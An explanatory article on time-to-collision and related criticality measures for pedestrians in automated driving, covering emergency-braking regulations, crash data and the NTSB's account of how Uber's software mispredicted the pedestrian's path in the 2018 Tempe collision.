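# Time-to-collision and other criticality measures for pedestrians in automated driving

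## What time-to-collision measures for a pedestrian

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users touch if neither changes speed or direction. For a pedestrian, it is the time until any part of the ego vehicle, the car making the estimate, touches her. Traffic engineers began using TTC in the early 1970s to grade near misses between cars. Developers of automated vehicles use it to identify which people and vehicles around a car it may soon hit. The assumption of constant velocity seldom holds for long for a pedestrian, who can stop or turn within a step or so, and it causes most of the difficulties with the measure.

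TTC is used as a proxy for criticality, a broader concept. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review of the measures in use, defines criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". Risk includes both the chance of a collision and the harm it would do, and TTC measures neither. A bus and a bicycle that are both three seconds away have the same TTC. The definition also doesn't specify how the situation continues, and constant velocity is only one possible assumption.

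Researchers who test a vehicle's perception apply the term "criticality" to individual road users. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) defines an object's criticality as the need to perceive it to avoid a dangerous situation. By this definition, a pedestrian crossing in front of the car is critical, but a car behind it driving in the opposite direction is not.

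### Position, velocity and map

The estimate starts from the pedestrian's position, her velocity and a map. On a vehicle, the position comes from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Software links successive detections of the same person into a track, the record of her positions over time, and computes her velocity from it, so any error in the positions carries over into the velocity. Radar measures speed directly, but only along the line from the sensor to the object, and a crossing pedestrian moves mostly at right angles to that line. The map is usually stored in the vehicle before the drive, and the vehicle locates itself on it.

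In a research dataset, the same quantities come from other sources. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, used inD, which contains about ten hours of drone video from four intersections without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. The drones hovered at up to 100 m and filmed 25 frames a second. Software extracted the tracks of 13,599 road users, with positions accurate to about 10 cm, and derived velocity and acceleration from them. Filming from above also reduces occlusion, the hiding of one object by another, which limits what a car's own sensors can detect. For the map, Avineri and colleagues used the layout of one intersection, which has a marked zebra crossing and several places where people cross informally.

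Gamerdinger and colleagues tested danger measures on DeepAccident, a simulated dataset, rather than recorded accidents, because accident databases include details such as the time of day and the driver's age but not velocities or vehicle dimensions. DeepAccident gives the position, size, heading and relative velocity of every object. These simulated values have no measurement error, so a measure tested on them has better inputs than it will get on a road.

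The plain TTC of a pedestrian can be calculated without a map, from the positions, velocities and outlines of the pedestrian and the vehicle. A map helps with distances on bends, where *CommonRoad-CriMe* (Lin and Althoff, 2023), an open-source toolbox of criticality measures, computes the gap to a vehicle ahead along the lane's centre line instead of in a straight line.

### Hayward's measure and its two-dimensional form

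Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed to grade traffic events by the time that remains until the two vehicles involved collide. The condition, as Hou, List and Guo (2014), in *New Algorithms for Computing the Time-to-Collision in Freeway Traffic Simulation Models*, quote it, is that the vehicles "continue at their present speed and on the same path". For one car behind another this gives a division:

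TTC = gap between the bumpers / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

If the car behind is no faster than the car ahead, the gap never closes, and engineers set TTC to infinity. A car driving at 10 m/s toward a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead in its lane has a TTC of 3.0 s.

The formula accounts for only one direction of travel, and a pedestrian crossing the road is not in the car's lane until she is already in front of it. The same problem occurs between cars. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues simulated a vehicle cutting in from the next lane and a lane-based TTC alarm set at 1 s. When the crash became unavoidable, the alarm had not gone off because the other vehicle was not yet in the lane.

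The two-dimensional form of TTC places the outlines of both road users on a plane, without reference to lanes, and moves each forward at its present velocity. TTC is the time at which the outlines first overlap, or infinite if they never do. For two circles, it is the smaller positive root of the quadratic equation obtained by squaring |p + vt| = R, where p is the relative position of the centres, v is the relative velocity and R is the sum of the radii. For rectangles, Hou and colleagues moved the shapes forward in small time steps and tested for overlap at each one. They also suggested using circles as a quick first check, since there is no collision if circles drawn around the two vehicles never meet, and a collision is certain if circles drawn inside them do.

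Time-to-collision is simpler to compute for rectangles that keep their heading. The method finds when the gap closes lengthwise and checks whether the outlines overlap sideways at that moment, then does the same with the directions swapped and keeps the smaller valid time. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, trace it to 2023 work by Guo and colleagues, which assumed that both vehicles point the same way. Behera and colleagues corrected for different headings and for the separate angle of a trailer. In 30 simulated cut-ins by a tractor-semitrailer, their version detected 14 of 15 sideswipes, while Guo's detected 7. Heading matters much less for a pedestrian, because a disc describes her outline well enough.

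### A crossing pedestrian in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a car 2 m wide and 4.5 m long drives straight ahead at 10 m/s. A pedestrian, modelled as a disc with a radius of 0.3 m, is 30 m ahead of the car's front bumper and 4 m to the side of its centre line, and walks straight across its path.

She and the car can touch only while her centre is within 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 m of the centre line. She enters this strip after walking 2.7 m and leaves it after 5.3 m, so at a walking speed of w she is in the car's path from 2.7/w to 5.3/w seconds. The front bumper reaches her path at 30/10 = 3.0 s, and the rear of the car has passed at 3.45 s. If her interval overlaps the car's, they collide, and TTC is the time at which the overlap begins. (This ignores the roundness of the disc, which shifts the times by about 0.03 s.) The front of the car hits her after 3.0 s if she walks at 0.90 to 1.77 m/s,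 a range that covers most ordinary walking speeds.

| Walking speed | Time in the car's path | Outcome | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | never | she stays where she is | infinite |
| 0.7 m/s | 3.86 to 7.57 s | she passes 0.41 s behind the car | infinite |
| 0.85 m/s | 3.18 to 6.24 s | she walks into the car's side | 3.2 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.70 to 5.30 s | the front hits her | 3.0 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.80 to 3.53 s | the front hits her | 3.0 s |
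| 1.9 m/s | 1.42 to 2.79 s | she clears the path 0.21 s before the car | infinite |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.35 to 2.65 s | she clears the path 0.35 s before the car | infinite |

At 2 m/s, she is just 0.7 m clear of the side of the car when its bumper draws level with her, but her TTC is infinite, the same as that of someone walking away down a side street. TTC has no intermediate value for a near miss, so it jumps from 3.0 s to infinity as her speed rises past 1.77 m/s.

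Now suppose that the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, and that the software computes her speed from two positions half a second apart, each wrong by 10 cm and in opposite directions. The computed speed is then off by 0.4 m/s. If the estimate is 1.9 m/s, the software predicts no collision, although at her true speed one would happen in three seconds. Using positions a full second apart would halve the error to 0.2 m/s, and the software would still predict the collision, but it would respond more slowly when she speeds up or stops.

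The effect of such an error shrinks as the car gets closer, so a constant-velocity forecast for a pedestrian is most reliable when there is least time to act on it. The range of walking speeds that lead to a frontal hit is 2.6 m divided by the time until the bumper arrives, which makes it 0.87 m/s wide at three seconds and 2.6 m/s wide at one second. With one second left, the woman walking at 1.5 m/s is 1 m from the centre line, and the front hits her at any speed up to 2.3 m/s, so an error of 0.4 m/s in her speed would not change the predicted hit.

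Better prediction helps only to a point. Avineri and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next 2.4 s of a pedestrian's path from the previous 1.6 s, her TTC history and the crossing zones. At the end of the 2.4 s, the predicted position was off by 0.49 m on average. The data came from a single intersection, and the tracks were cleaner than those a moving car would record. An error of half a metre can change whether a collision is predicted for a pedestrian who will only just get across, though not for one heading for the middle of the bumper.

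TTC is often infinite where paths cross. Westhofen and colleagues explain this with a model that treats road users as points. Even when two paths intersect, the model predicts a collision only if both points are in the same place at the same instant, which hardly ever happens. Modelling road users with a real width makes a predicted collision more likely, as does computing several possible trajectories for each. The review still advises against relying on TTC alone at urban intersections.

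A cruder calculation avoids the jump. *TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026), a navigation system for service robots that share corridors with people, keeps Hayward's division but applies it along the straight line between robot and pedestrian. It subtracts the two radii from the distance and divides the result by the speed at which the distance is shrinking. This is exact head-on and too short in every other case, because at constant velocities the distance shrinks more and more slowly. In the example above, with a disc of 1 m radius in place of the car's front, this closing-speed TTC is about 2.8 s for the woman who gets across at 2 m/s, and 2.9 s for a woman who stands still 4 m to the side. The calculation therefore gives the near miss a finite value, but it also makes a bystander look almost as urgent as someone in the road.

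That may be an acceptable trade-off for a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s. When Malmir and colleagues retrained their system without the feature, it reached its goal 4 to 7 percentage points less often. Even with the feature, collisions occurred in 4.5% of simulated runs among five pedestrians and 17.4% among ten. The simulation added an error of about 10 cm to the positions the system received but computed TTC from the exact positions, so the experiment did not test the weakness shown in the walking example.

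### Why TTC needs a threshold

Every pedestrian on a collision course has a finite TTC, even one the car would reach in half a minute, so triggering a warning or an emergency stop requires a threshold below which the pedestrian counts as critical. Published thresholds differ widely. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, a measure of how safe a vehicle's perception is, found values between 1 and 4 s in the literature. Westhofen (2026), in *Criticality Metrics*, the online catalogue that accompanies the 2022 review, lists 1, 1.22, 1.5 and 3 s from different studies. At 10 m/s, the range from 1 to 4 s corresponds to gaps of 10 to 40 m. The pedestrian whom the car will hit in 3.0 s is critical under a 4 s threshold but not under a 1.5 s threshold.

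Some of these measures began as tools for studying human drivers. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong recount in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that Hayward plotted TTC during an encounter. It fell to a minimum, then rose once somebody braked or swerved, and Hayward used the minimum to measure how close the road users had come to colliding. Swedish researchers preferred the TTC when evasive action began, and classed a conflict as serious if that value was below 1.5 s. They estimated on the order of one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts at urban intersections.

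When the Swedish researchers moved on to rural intersections, where speeds are higher, their single TTC threshold no longer worked. A car at 10 m/s with a TTC of 1.5 s has 15 m in which to stop, which takes a steady deceleration of 3.3 m/s². At 20 m/s the same TTC leaves 30 m, and the car has to brake at 6.7 m/s², close to the most that tyres can achieve on a dry road. Svensson and Hydén therefore graded conflicts by TTC divided by closing speed. For the same reason, the latest braking point, the TTC below which braking can no longer prevent the collision, rises with speed.

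The 2025 work by Gamerdinger and colleagues replaces the TTC threshold with a smooth criticality curve that falls from 0.99 at a TTC of 1 s through 0.5 at 2.5 s to 0.01 at 4 s. This removes the sudden change at the threshold, but the position of the curve must still be chosen, and the curve doesn't help when TTC is infinite. For pedestrians, they use a circle whose radius is the distance the pedestrian covers in four seconds, 5 to 6 m at a normal walk, and treat her as fully critical when she is closer than that. The radius depends on her speed and not on the car's, so a pedestrian 30 m ahead of a car that will reach her in three seconds is outside the circle.

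### Post-encroachment time, stopping distance and reachability

Gamerdinger and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, sort the measures into those that rest on time, on distance and on reachability. Besides TTC, the time-based measure that matters most for crossing paths is post-encroachment time (PET), which goes back to a 1978 study by Allen and colleagues. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and the other entering it:

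PET = time at which the later one enters − time at which the earlier one leaves

PET has a value exactly when TTC has none. The woman who crosses at 2 m/s leaves the car's path at 2.65 s and the car reaches her line at 3.0 s, so PET is 0.35 s. Westhofen's catalogue lists values below 1 s (1.5 s in another study) as critical and values above 2 s as normal traffic, so her crossing was critical. If the car hits her, both are in the shared area at once and PET is undefined.

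The drawback of PET is that it can only be measured after the event. To estimate it in advance, a vehicle has to predict both times. If it assumes constant velocities, errors in the pedestrian's speed affect the result again, although they now shift it by a few tenths of a second instead of leaving no value at all. PET can also understate the danger of an encounter. A driver who brakes hard at the last moment and then has to pick up speed again enters the shared area late, which gives a large PET after a dangerous approach.

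Two related measures are the time to the closest encounter and the distance at that moment. For the woman at 2 m/s, these are about 3.0 s and 0.7 m. The *EPSM* measure includes both for vehicles, to catch near misses. On a busy street many close encounters are harmless, since people often pass slow cars at arm's length.

Stopping distance does not depend on the pedestrian's velocity. A car at speed v that brakes at a deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop, which at 10 m/s and 8 m/s² is 6.25 m. If the distance to the shared area divided by the stopping distance is below 1, the car cannot stop in time. In the example this ratio is 30/6.25 = 4.8 whether she walks at 1.5 m/s, walks at 2 m/s or stands still, so errors in her track do not affect it. However, the ratio is also the same for a person about to step out and one waiting for a bus. The formula also omits the delay before the brakes act,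 and a delay of half a second adds 5 m at this speed, nearly doubling the distance.

Reachability-based measures use a road user's reachable set, which is all the positions she could occupy at a given time within limits on how she can move. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines a reachable-set TTC as the earliest time at which the sets of the ego vehicle and the other road user overlap. The woman who stands still 4 m from the centre line could, at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s, be in the car's path within a second, long before the car arrives, so her reachable-set TTC is finite even though her constant-velocity TTC is infinite. In a simulated urban scene with another vehicle, Lin and Althoff similarly found an infinite TTC but a worst-case TTC of 1.10 s. A worst-case TTC doesn't measure how often the worst case happens, and Lin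 and Althoff remark that this makes a warning threshold hard to set.

### Recall and precision

Once it has a threshold, each of these measures divides the pedestrians around the car into flagged and unflagged. Recall and precision measure how good the division is. Recall is the share of truly critical pedestrians that the measure flags, TP/(TP + FN), and precision is the share of its flags that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Here TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false flags, and FN the number of critical pedestrians the measure misses.

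In an invented example, a car passes 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 10 are truly critical. A strict threshold flags 4 people, all of them critical, so precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.4. A looser threshold flags 60 people, including 9 of the 10 critical ones, which raises recall to 0.9 but lowers precision to 0.15. With the looser threshold, a car that brakes at every flag would make 51 needless stops.

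Westhofen's catalogue rates the measures by sensitivity (recall) and by specificity, the share of uncritical cases that a measure does not flag. A measure can have high specificity and still have poor precision. The generous threshold above flags only 5% of the uncritical pedestrians, but most of its flags are wrong because uncritical pedestrians far outnumber critical ones. The catalogue gives TTC medium sensitivity and high specificity, and a worst-case TTC almost perfect sensitivity and low specificity. This fits the walking example, where constant velocity misses the near miss and reachability includes the bystander. On simulated accidents, Gamerdinger and colleagues also found that the pedestrians TTC flagged were nearly always critical, but that it flagged very few of the critical ones.

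Both numbers depend on knowing who was truly critical, and no standard for that exists. Gamerdinger and colleagues made two sets of labels for their simulated data. One requires three existing measures to agree, including a TTC below 3 s, so it is a poor test of TTC itself. The other depends on whether the object could reach the ego vehicle's trajectory, so it favours reachability-based measures.

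Yan and colleagues took a different approach, for vehicles only. They replayed recorded trajectories and computed, for each moment, whether the ego vehicle still had any manoeuvre that would have avoided the crash. A good measure must trigger a warning before the last moment when the crash was avoidable, and preferably not much earlier. This method has the great advantage of not relying on a forecast, but it assumes that over a short horizon the other road user would have moved the same way whatever the ego vehicle did. That is reasonable enough for cars on a highway. A pedestrian, however, may stop or start running because she sees a car coming. The recording shows how she responded to the car as it actually drove, and she may have moved differently if it had braked.

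## Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most widely deployed use of pedestrian TTC. In a human-driven car, it brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Almost all light vehicles in the United States now come with some form of AEB, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

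The software repeats the same steps many times a second. It detects a pedestrian in the camera image or radar data and computes her velocity from her track. It then predicts whether she and the car will reach the same place at the same time, using the two-dimensional form of TTC or a similar measure. If so, it compares the TTC with one threshold for warning the driver and a lower one for braking.

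### The latest braking point

The latest braking point follows from the stopping distance, v²/(2a) at speed v and deceleration a. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in v²/(2a) divided by v, which gives:

latest braking point = v/(2a)

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant deceleration a can stop before reaching a pedestrian in its path only if it starts braking at a time-to-collision of at least v/(2a). At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and 9 m/s², which is hard braking on dry asphalt, this minimum is 13.9/18 = 0.77 s, at a distance of 10.7 m. It grows in proportion to speed, from 0.31 s at 20 km/h to 0.93 s at 60 km/h. On a slippery road that allows only 5 m/s², it is 1.39 s at 50 km/h.

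Brakes also need time to build up force. If the deceleration rises evenly from zero to 9 m/s² over 0.4 s, the latest braking point comes earlier by about half that time. At 50 km/h, it moves from a time-to-collision of 0.77 s to 0.97 s. Any delay before the brakes begin to act, such as the time the software takes to confirm a detection, moves this point earlier by the full length of the delay.

The table applies this to a 2 m wide car travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h. If neither reacts, the middle of the bumper will hit the pedestrian. The table leaves out the time the brakes take to build up force.

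| TTC when full braking starts | Distance ahead | Her position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 27.8 m | 1.8 m outside the car's path | car stops 17 m short |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 1.1 m outside | car stops 10 m short |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 0.4 m outside | car stops 3 m short |
| 0.77 s | 10.7 m | at the edge | car just stops |
| 0.6 s | 8.3 m | in front of the car | impact at 24 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | in front of the car | impact at 30 km/h |

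### Why systems brake late

Braking hard at a TTC of 1.5 s would often be unnecessary, although the first two rows make early braking look like the best choice. A pedestrian can stop within a step, or about 0.7 m, and at 1.5 s she is still 1.1 m from the car's path. Many people walk up to the kerb at full speed and stop there, so the car would repeatedly brake for people who were never going to step in front of it. Once the TTC falls below about 1.2 s, she has less than a step left, and the forecast of a collision becomes much more reliable.

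Allowing for the time the brakes take to build up force, the car in the example has to start braking at 0.97 s. This leaves about a quarter of a second in which the forecast is good and braking still prevents the collision. The margin shrinks with speed and is gone at about 65 km/h. Above that speed, the car has to brake before it can reliably forecast whether the pedestrian will stop, or risk hitting her.

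False alarms may lead a driver behind to run into a car that brakes for no visible reason, and an annoyed owner may switch the system off. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) drafts vehicle regulations for many countries, including rules on emergency braking. The introduction to those rules in *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), the Spanish edition of UN Regulation 152, states that real-world conditions must not cause so many false warnings or brakings that they encourage the driver to deactivate the system.

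Another reason to delay automatic braking is that the driver may still steer. Moving a car sideways by a distance y at a lateral acceleration b takes √(2y/b), whatever its speed. Moving 1.3 m at 6 m/s² takes 0.66 s, so above roughly 43 km/h a driver can in principle still swerve around a pedestrian when it's too late to stop. The group that drafted Regulation 152 discussed both limits in 2018. The working papers listed on the *UN Regulation No. 152* page of GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, include a British position on the "last point to brake" and "last point to steer", and German data on the last point to steer for various cars and speeds.

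### UN Regulation 152

UNECE defines TTC using Hayward's division, applied along the car's direction of travel. For a pedestrian crossing at right angles, this is the distance ahead divided by the car's speed. The pedestrian's sideways motion does not affect TTC, so a person standing on the pavement has the same TTC as one in the lane at the same distance ahead. A system therefore has to check separately whether the paths cross. India has adopted the same definition in its standard AIS 185 (ICAT, 2026).

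The regulation sets no TTC threshold for pedestrians. UNECE instead limits the speed at which the car may hit the test target and leaves the timing to the manufacturer. The system must work at least from 20 to 60 km/h and demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². For a passenger car, the maximum impact speeds are:

| Speed of the car | Maximum impact speed |
|---|---|
| 20 to 40 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 42 km/h | 0 km/h (10 km/h at maximum mass) |
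| 45 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 55 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 35 km/h |

These limits on impact speed correspond to full braking that starts at a time-to-collision of about 0.6 s, for any initial speed above 40 km/h. A car that slows from 50 to 25 km/h at 9 m/s² travels 8.0 m, which it would have covered in 0.58 s without braking. The same calculation gives 0.62 s for 45 km/h and 0.61 s for 60 km/h. At that point, a pedestrian walking toward the middle of the bumper is already in front of the car. A system can therefore meet the requirement even if it waits until she is at the edge of the car's path. Waiting keeps false alarms rare and leaves the driver time to steer, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would still hit her at 25 km/h.

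For a car ahead, the system normally has to warn the driver at least 0.8 s before it brakes. Because there is less time with a pedestrian, the warning may come at the same moment as the braking, too late for the driver to act on it.

The limits apply only under favourable conditions. The pedestrian must be clearly visible and cross at a right angle at no more than 5 km/h, on a dry, flat road, in daylight of at least 2,000 lux. The car must be driving straight, and the expected point of impact must lie within 0.2 m of its centre line. Only one pedestrian may be crossing, with nothing else close to her. Outside these conditions, UNECE requires only that the system doesn't switch itself off or change its strategy without good reason, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate this.

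Regulation 152 covers cars that have the system and lets each country decide whether to make it compulsory. In Australia, for example, the Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* applies to new models from November 2027 and to all new vehicles a year later. Emergency braking for pedestrians at night may be addressed next. Germany suggested work on it in September 2025, and several delegations reacted positively, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025).

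### The US standard, FMVSS 127

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in May 2024. It is much stricter than the UN rule, since the car must not touch the pedestrian mannequin at all. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the text in the government's online code of regulations, sets out these tests:

| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Pedestrian's speed | Light |
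|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, struck at the middle of the front | 10 to 60 km/h | 5 km/h | day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the right, struck a quarter of the way in | 10 to 60 km/h | 5 km/h | day |
| Adult running from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | 8 km/h | day |
| Child emerging from behind two parked cars on the right | 10 to 50 km/h | 5 km/h | day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10 to 55 km/h | 0 km/h | day and dark |
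| Adult walking along the lane, away from the car | 10 to 65 km/h | 5 km/h | day and dark |

"Day" means at least 2,000 lux and "dark" at most 0.2 lux, with the headlamps on low beam in some runs and high beam in others. The test uses TTC only to set up the run. The test driver must hold speed and direction steady from 4.0 s before the expected contact, which is 67 m at 60 km/h. As in the UN rule, the manufacturer decides when the vehicle brakes.

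A no-contact rule at 60 km/h nevertheless requires early braking. The car must start braking at a time-to-collision of at least 0.93 s, or about 1.1 s with the brake build-up assumed above. At that point, the running adult is still 1.5 m outside the path of a car 2 m wide, and the adult who will be struck a quarter of the way across the car's front is 1 m outside it. The car therefore has to brake for people who could still stop, which the UN rule does not require.

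The parked-car test leaves even less time. The child's path runs 1 m beyond the front of the farther parked car, whose side is at least 2.2 m from the test car's centre line. With a sensor in the middle of the test car, the child comes into view about 1.7 s before impact at 50 km/h. If braking must start 0.97 s before impact, the system has about 0.7 s to detect her, build a track and decide whether to brake. A velocity estimated from such a short track is inaccurate, but this close to impact the error rarely changes the forecast.

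FMVSS 127 also includes two tests for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, and in both cases any braking the system adds to the driver's must stay below 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²). Neither test includes a pedestrian, so a car that braked for everyone who walked up to a kerb would pass both. The standard therefore penalises late braking but does not discourage the false alarms that matter most for pedestrians.

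The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' association, petitioned against NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule, FMVSS 127, and then sued in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Its president had predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA had estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year, including lives saved in collisions between vehicles. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule.

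On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that safety campaigners called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" and pointed out that the government was also speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

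### Euro NCAP and real crashes

Euro NCAP is a European programme that rates new cars for consumers. Its tests are voluntary, but manufacturers design for them. An early version of Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (VRU stands for vulnerable road user) used the constant-velocity form of TTC and included a child running out from behind an obstruction. Later versions added scenarios, all on a clean test track. The 2026 protocols began to test "robustness", meaning whether a system still works when the scene is less tidy than the standard test, for instance when there is street furniture near the pedestrian. These tests change only one parameter of an existing 2023 scenario. The next update is due in 2029.

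In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, who supported Euro NCAP in designing the new variations, examine how far the tests are from real crashes. They combined German and Swedish crash databases, insurance claims and traffic measurements. The most common type of crash is the straight crossing, in which the car drives straight ahead and the pedestrian crosses its path. It makes up 52 to 69% of crashes between cars and pedestrians and 63 to 82% of the deaths. The top of both ranges comes from unweighted German data, which over-represent this type. When the data are weighted to match all police-reported crashes in Germany, the shares are 52% and 63%, and Swedish insurance data give 53% and 68%. It is therefore reasonable to say that straight crossings make up about half of the crashes and two thirds of the deaths.

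The standard tests therefore focus on the right kind of crash. Turning cars account for another 12 to 16% of crashes but only 4 to 6% of deaths, and neither the UN nor the US pedestrian tests include them. Reversing cars account for 7 to 17% of crashes, which are outside the scope of a forward-facing system.

Real straight-crossing crashes differ a lot from the track tests. Something obstructed the view in 41% of the German cases and at least 37% of the Swedish insurance cases. Petersson and colleagues studied 140 crashes in detail, and in 67 of them the pedestrian was at least partly hidden just before stepping out. The obstacle was a moving or temporarily stopped vehicle in 32 cases and a parked one in 12, whereas the US test uses only parked cars. Posts, fences, bins or similar objects were present in 124 of the 140. These cases are not a random sample, so the proportions are rough, but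 the UN condition that nothing else be close to the pedestrian clearly excludes many real crashes.

Lighting is the other large difference. In Sweden, 57% of fatal straight crossings happened at night, dusk or dawn, compared with 28% of straight crossings of all severities in Germany. The UN test takes place in daylight.

Pedestrians in 471 reconstructed German crashes also moved faster on average than those in most tests, at 7 km/h (with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 km/h) rather than 5 km/h. Two seconds before impact, the cars averaged 37 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right and 44 km/h when the pedestrian came from the left. The drivers' strongest braking averaged less than 2 m/s², so most of them hardly braked, which left a lot of room for automatic braking to help.

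Petersson and colleagues measured pedestrians' speeds at a Stockholm junction and found that they kept a steady speed while crossing, 90% of them between 4.5 and 6.5 km/h, but slowed down before the kerb and sped up just as they stepped into the road. The constant-velocity assumption therefore holds well once a pedestrian is in the road but poorly in the second before, when the braking decision has to be made for a car at 50 or 60 km/h. The speed measured during her approach is lower than her speed in the road, so the software may predict that the car will pass before she reaches its path. The test mannequin does not reproduce this change of speed at the kerb, since it reaches its final speed within 1.5 m and keeps it.

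Studies of real crashes confirm that the benefit is smaller than the test results suggest. Petersson and colleagues cite a dozen of them as evidence that driver assistance has had a limited effect on crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. One of these, a 2022 analysis of US police reports by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars with pedestrian AEB had about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. She found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads in the dark, at speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. The institute's president, David Harkey, told Carrier Management (2024) that it had asked NHTSA to require night tests because of the poor results in the dark.

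All these figures are for cars with a driver, for whom AEB is a last resort. When an automated function controls the speed, UNECE allows the manufacturer to suspend AEB or change its timing if the vehicle avoids collisions at least as well as it would with AEB. The developers of the automated system must then balance late braking against false alarms themselves, as Uber's developers did when they suppressed hard braking for one second in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

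## The Tempe collision of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the vehicle, a Volvo XC90 SUV, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The SUV's radar detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when she was 107 m away. The road was dry and lit, nothing blocked the view, and the system reported no sensor faults, but the software did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 s before impact.

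The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the recordings from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified the woman at each moment and where it predicted she would go. The final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds distances and the dimensions of the road.

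The northbound side of Mill Avenue is 15.5 m wide at the crash site. From the median, it has about 6 m of road where two left-turn lanes begin to form, a left and a right through lane of 4.1 m each, and a bicycle lane. The SUV was travelling in the right through lane at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The woman came from the median, and the radar first detected her when she was 3 m from its kerb. She walked a little over 9 m in the next 5.6 s, a brisk pace of about 1.7 m/s.

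### How the software predicted paths

Uber's software tracked each detected object, computed its heading and velocity, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then assigned the object a goal, the direction an object of that class would normally head. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software generated several possible paths from the goal and the track, and adjusted the SUV's plan if one of them crossed the SUV's path.

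Three design rules undermined this method in Tempe:

- When the class of an object changed, the software no longer used its track. The object had a position but no earlier positions from which to compute a velocity, so the prediction depended on its class.
- An object of class "other" had no goal. The software assumed that it would stay where it was, and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the SUV's path.
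- A pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that she would cross by using her measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

### From first detection to impact

The times, classes and predicted paths below come from the NTSB. Her position in the later rows follows from her walking speed.

| Time before impact | Where she was | Class | Predicted path | Why the software found no conflict |
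|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | turn-lane area | vehicle (radar) | none | no path to compare, and she was outside the SUV's lane |
| 5.2 s | turn-lane area | other (lidar) | stays in place | new object, so no track and no velocity |
| 4.2 s | turn-lane area | vehicle | stays in place | class changed, track discarded |
| 3.9 s | entering the left through lane | vehicle | along the left through lane | a vehicle follows its lane, parallel to the SUV |
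| 3.8 to 2.7 s | left through lane | vehicle and other in turn | in place or along the lane in turn | track discarded at every change |
| 2.6 s | middle of the left through lane | bicycle | stays in place | class changed, track discarded |
| 2.5 s | middle of the left through lane | bicycle | along the left through lane | a bicycle follows its lane, parallel to the SUV |
| 1.5 s | edge of the SUV's lane | other | stays in place, partly in the SUV's path | the SUV could steer around a stationary object |
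| 1.2 s | in the SUV's lane | bicycle | along the SUV's lane | conflict found, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | in front of the SUV | bicycle | along the SUV's lane | conflict remains, gradual slowdown planned |

Until 1.5 s before impact, the software predicted that the pedestrian would either stand still to the left of the SUV's lane or move parallel to it. Neither path meets the SUV's, so her TTC was infinite under both predictions. The software had her position throughout but not her sideways motion, which it could measure only from an unbroken track.

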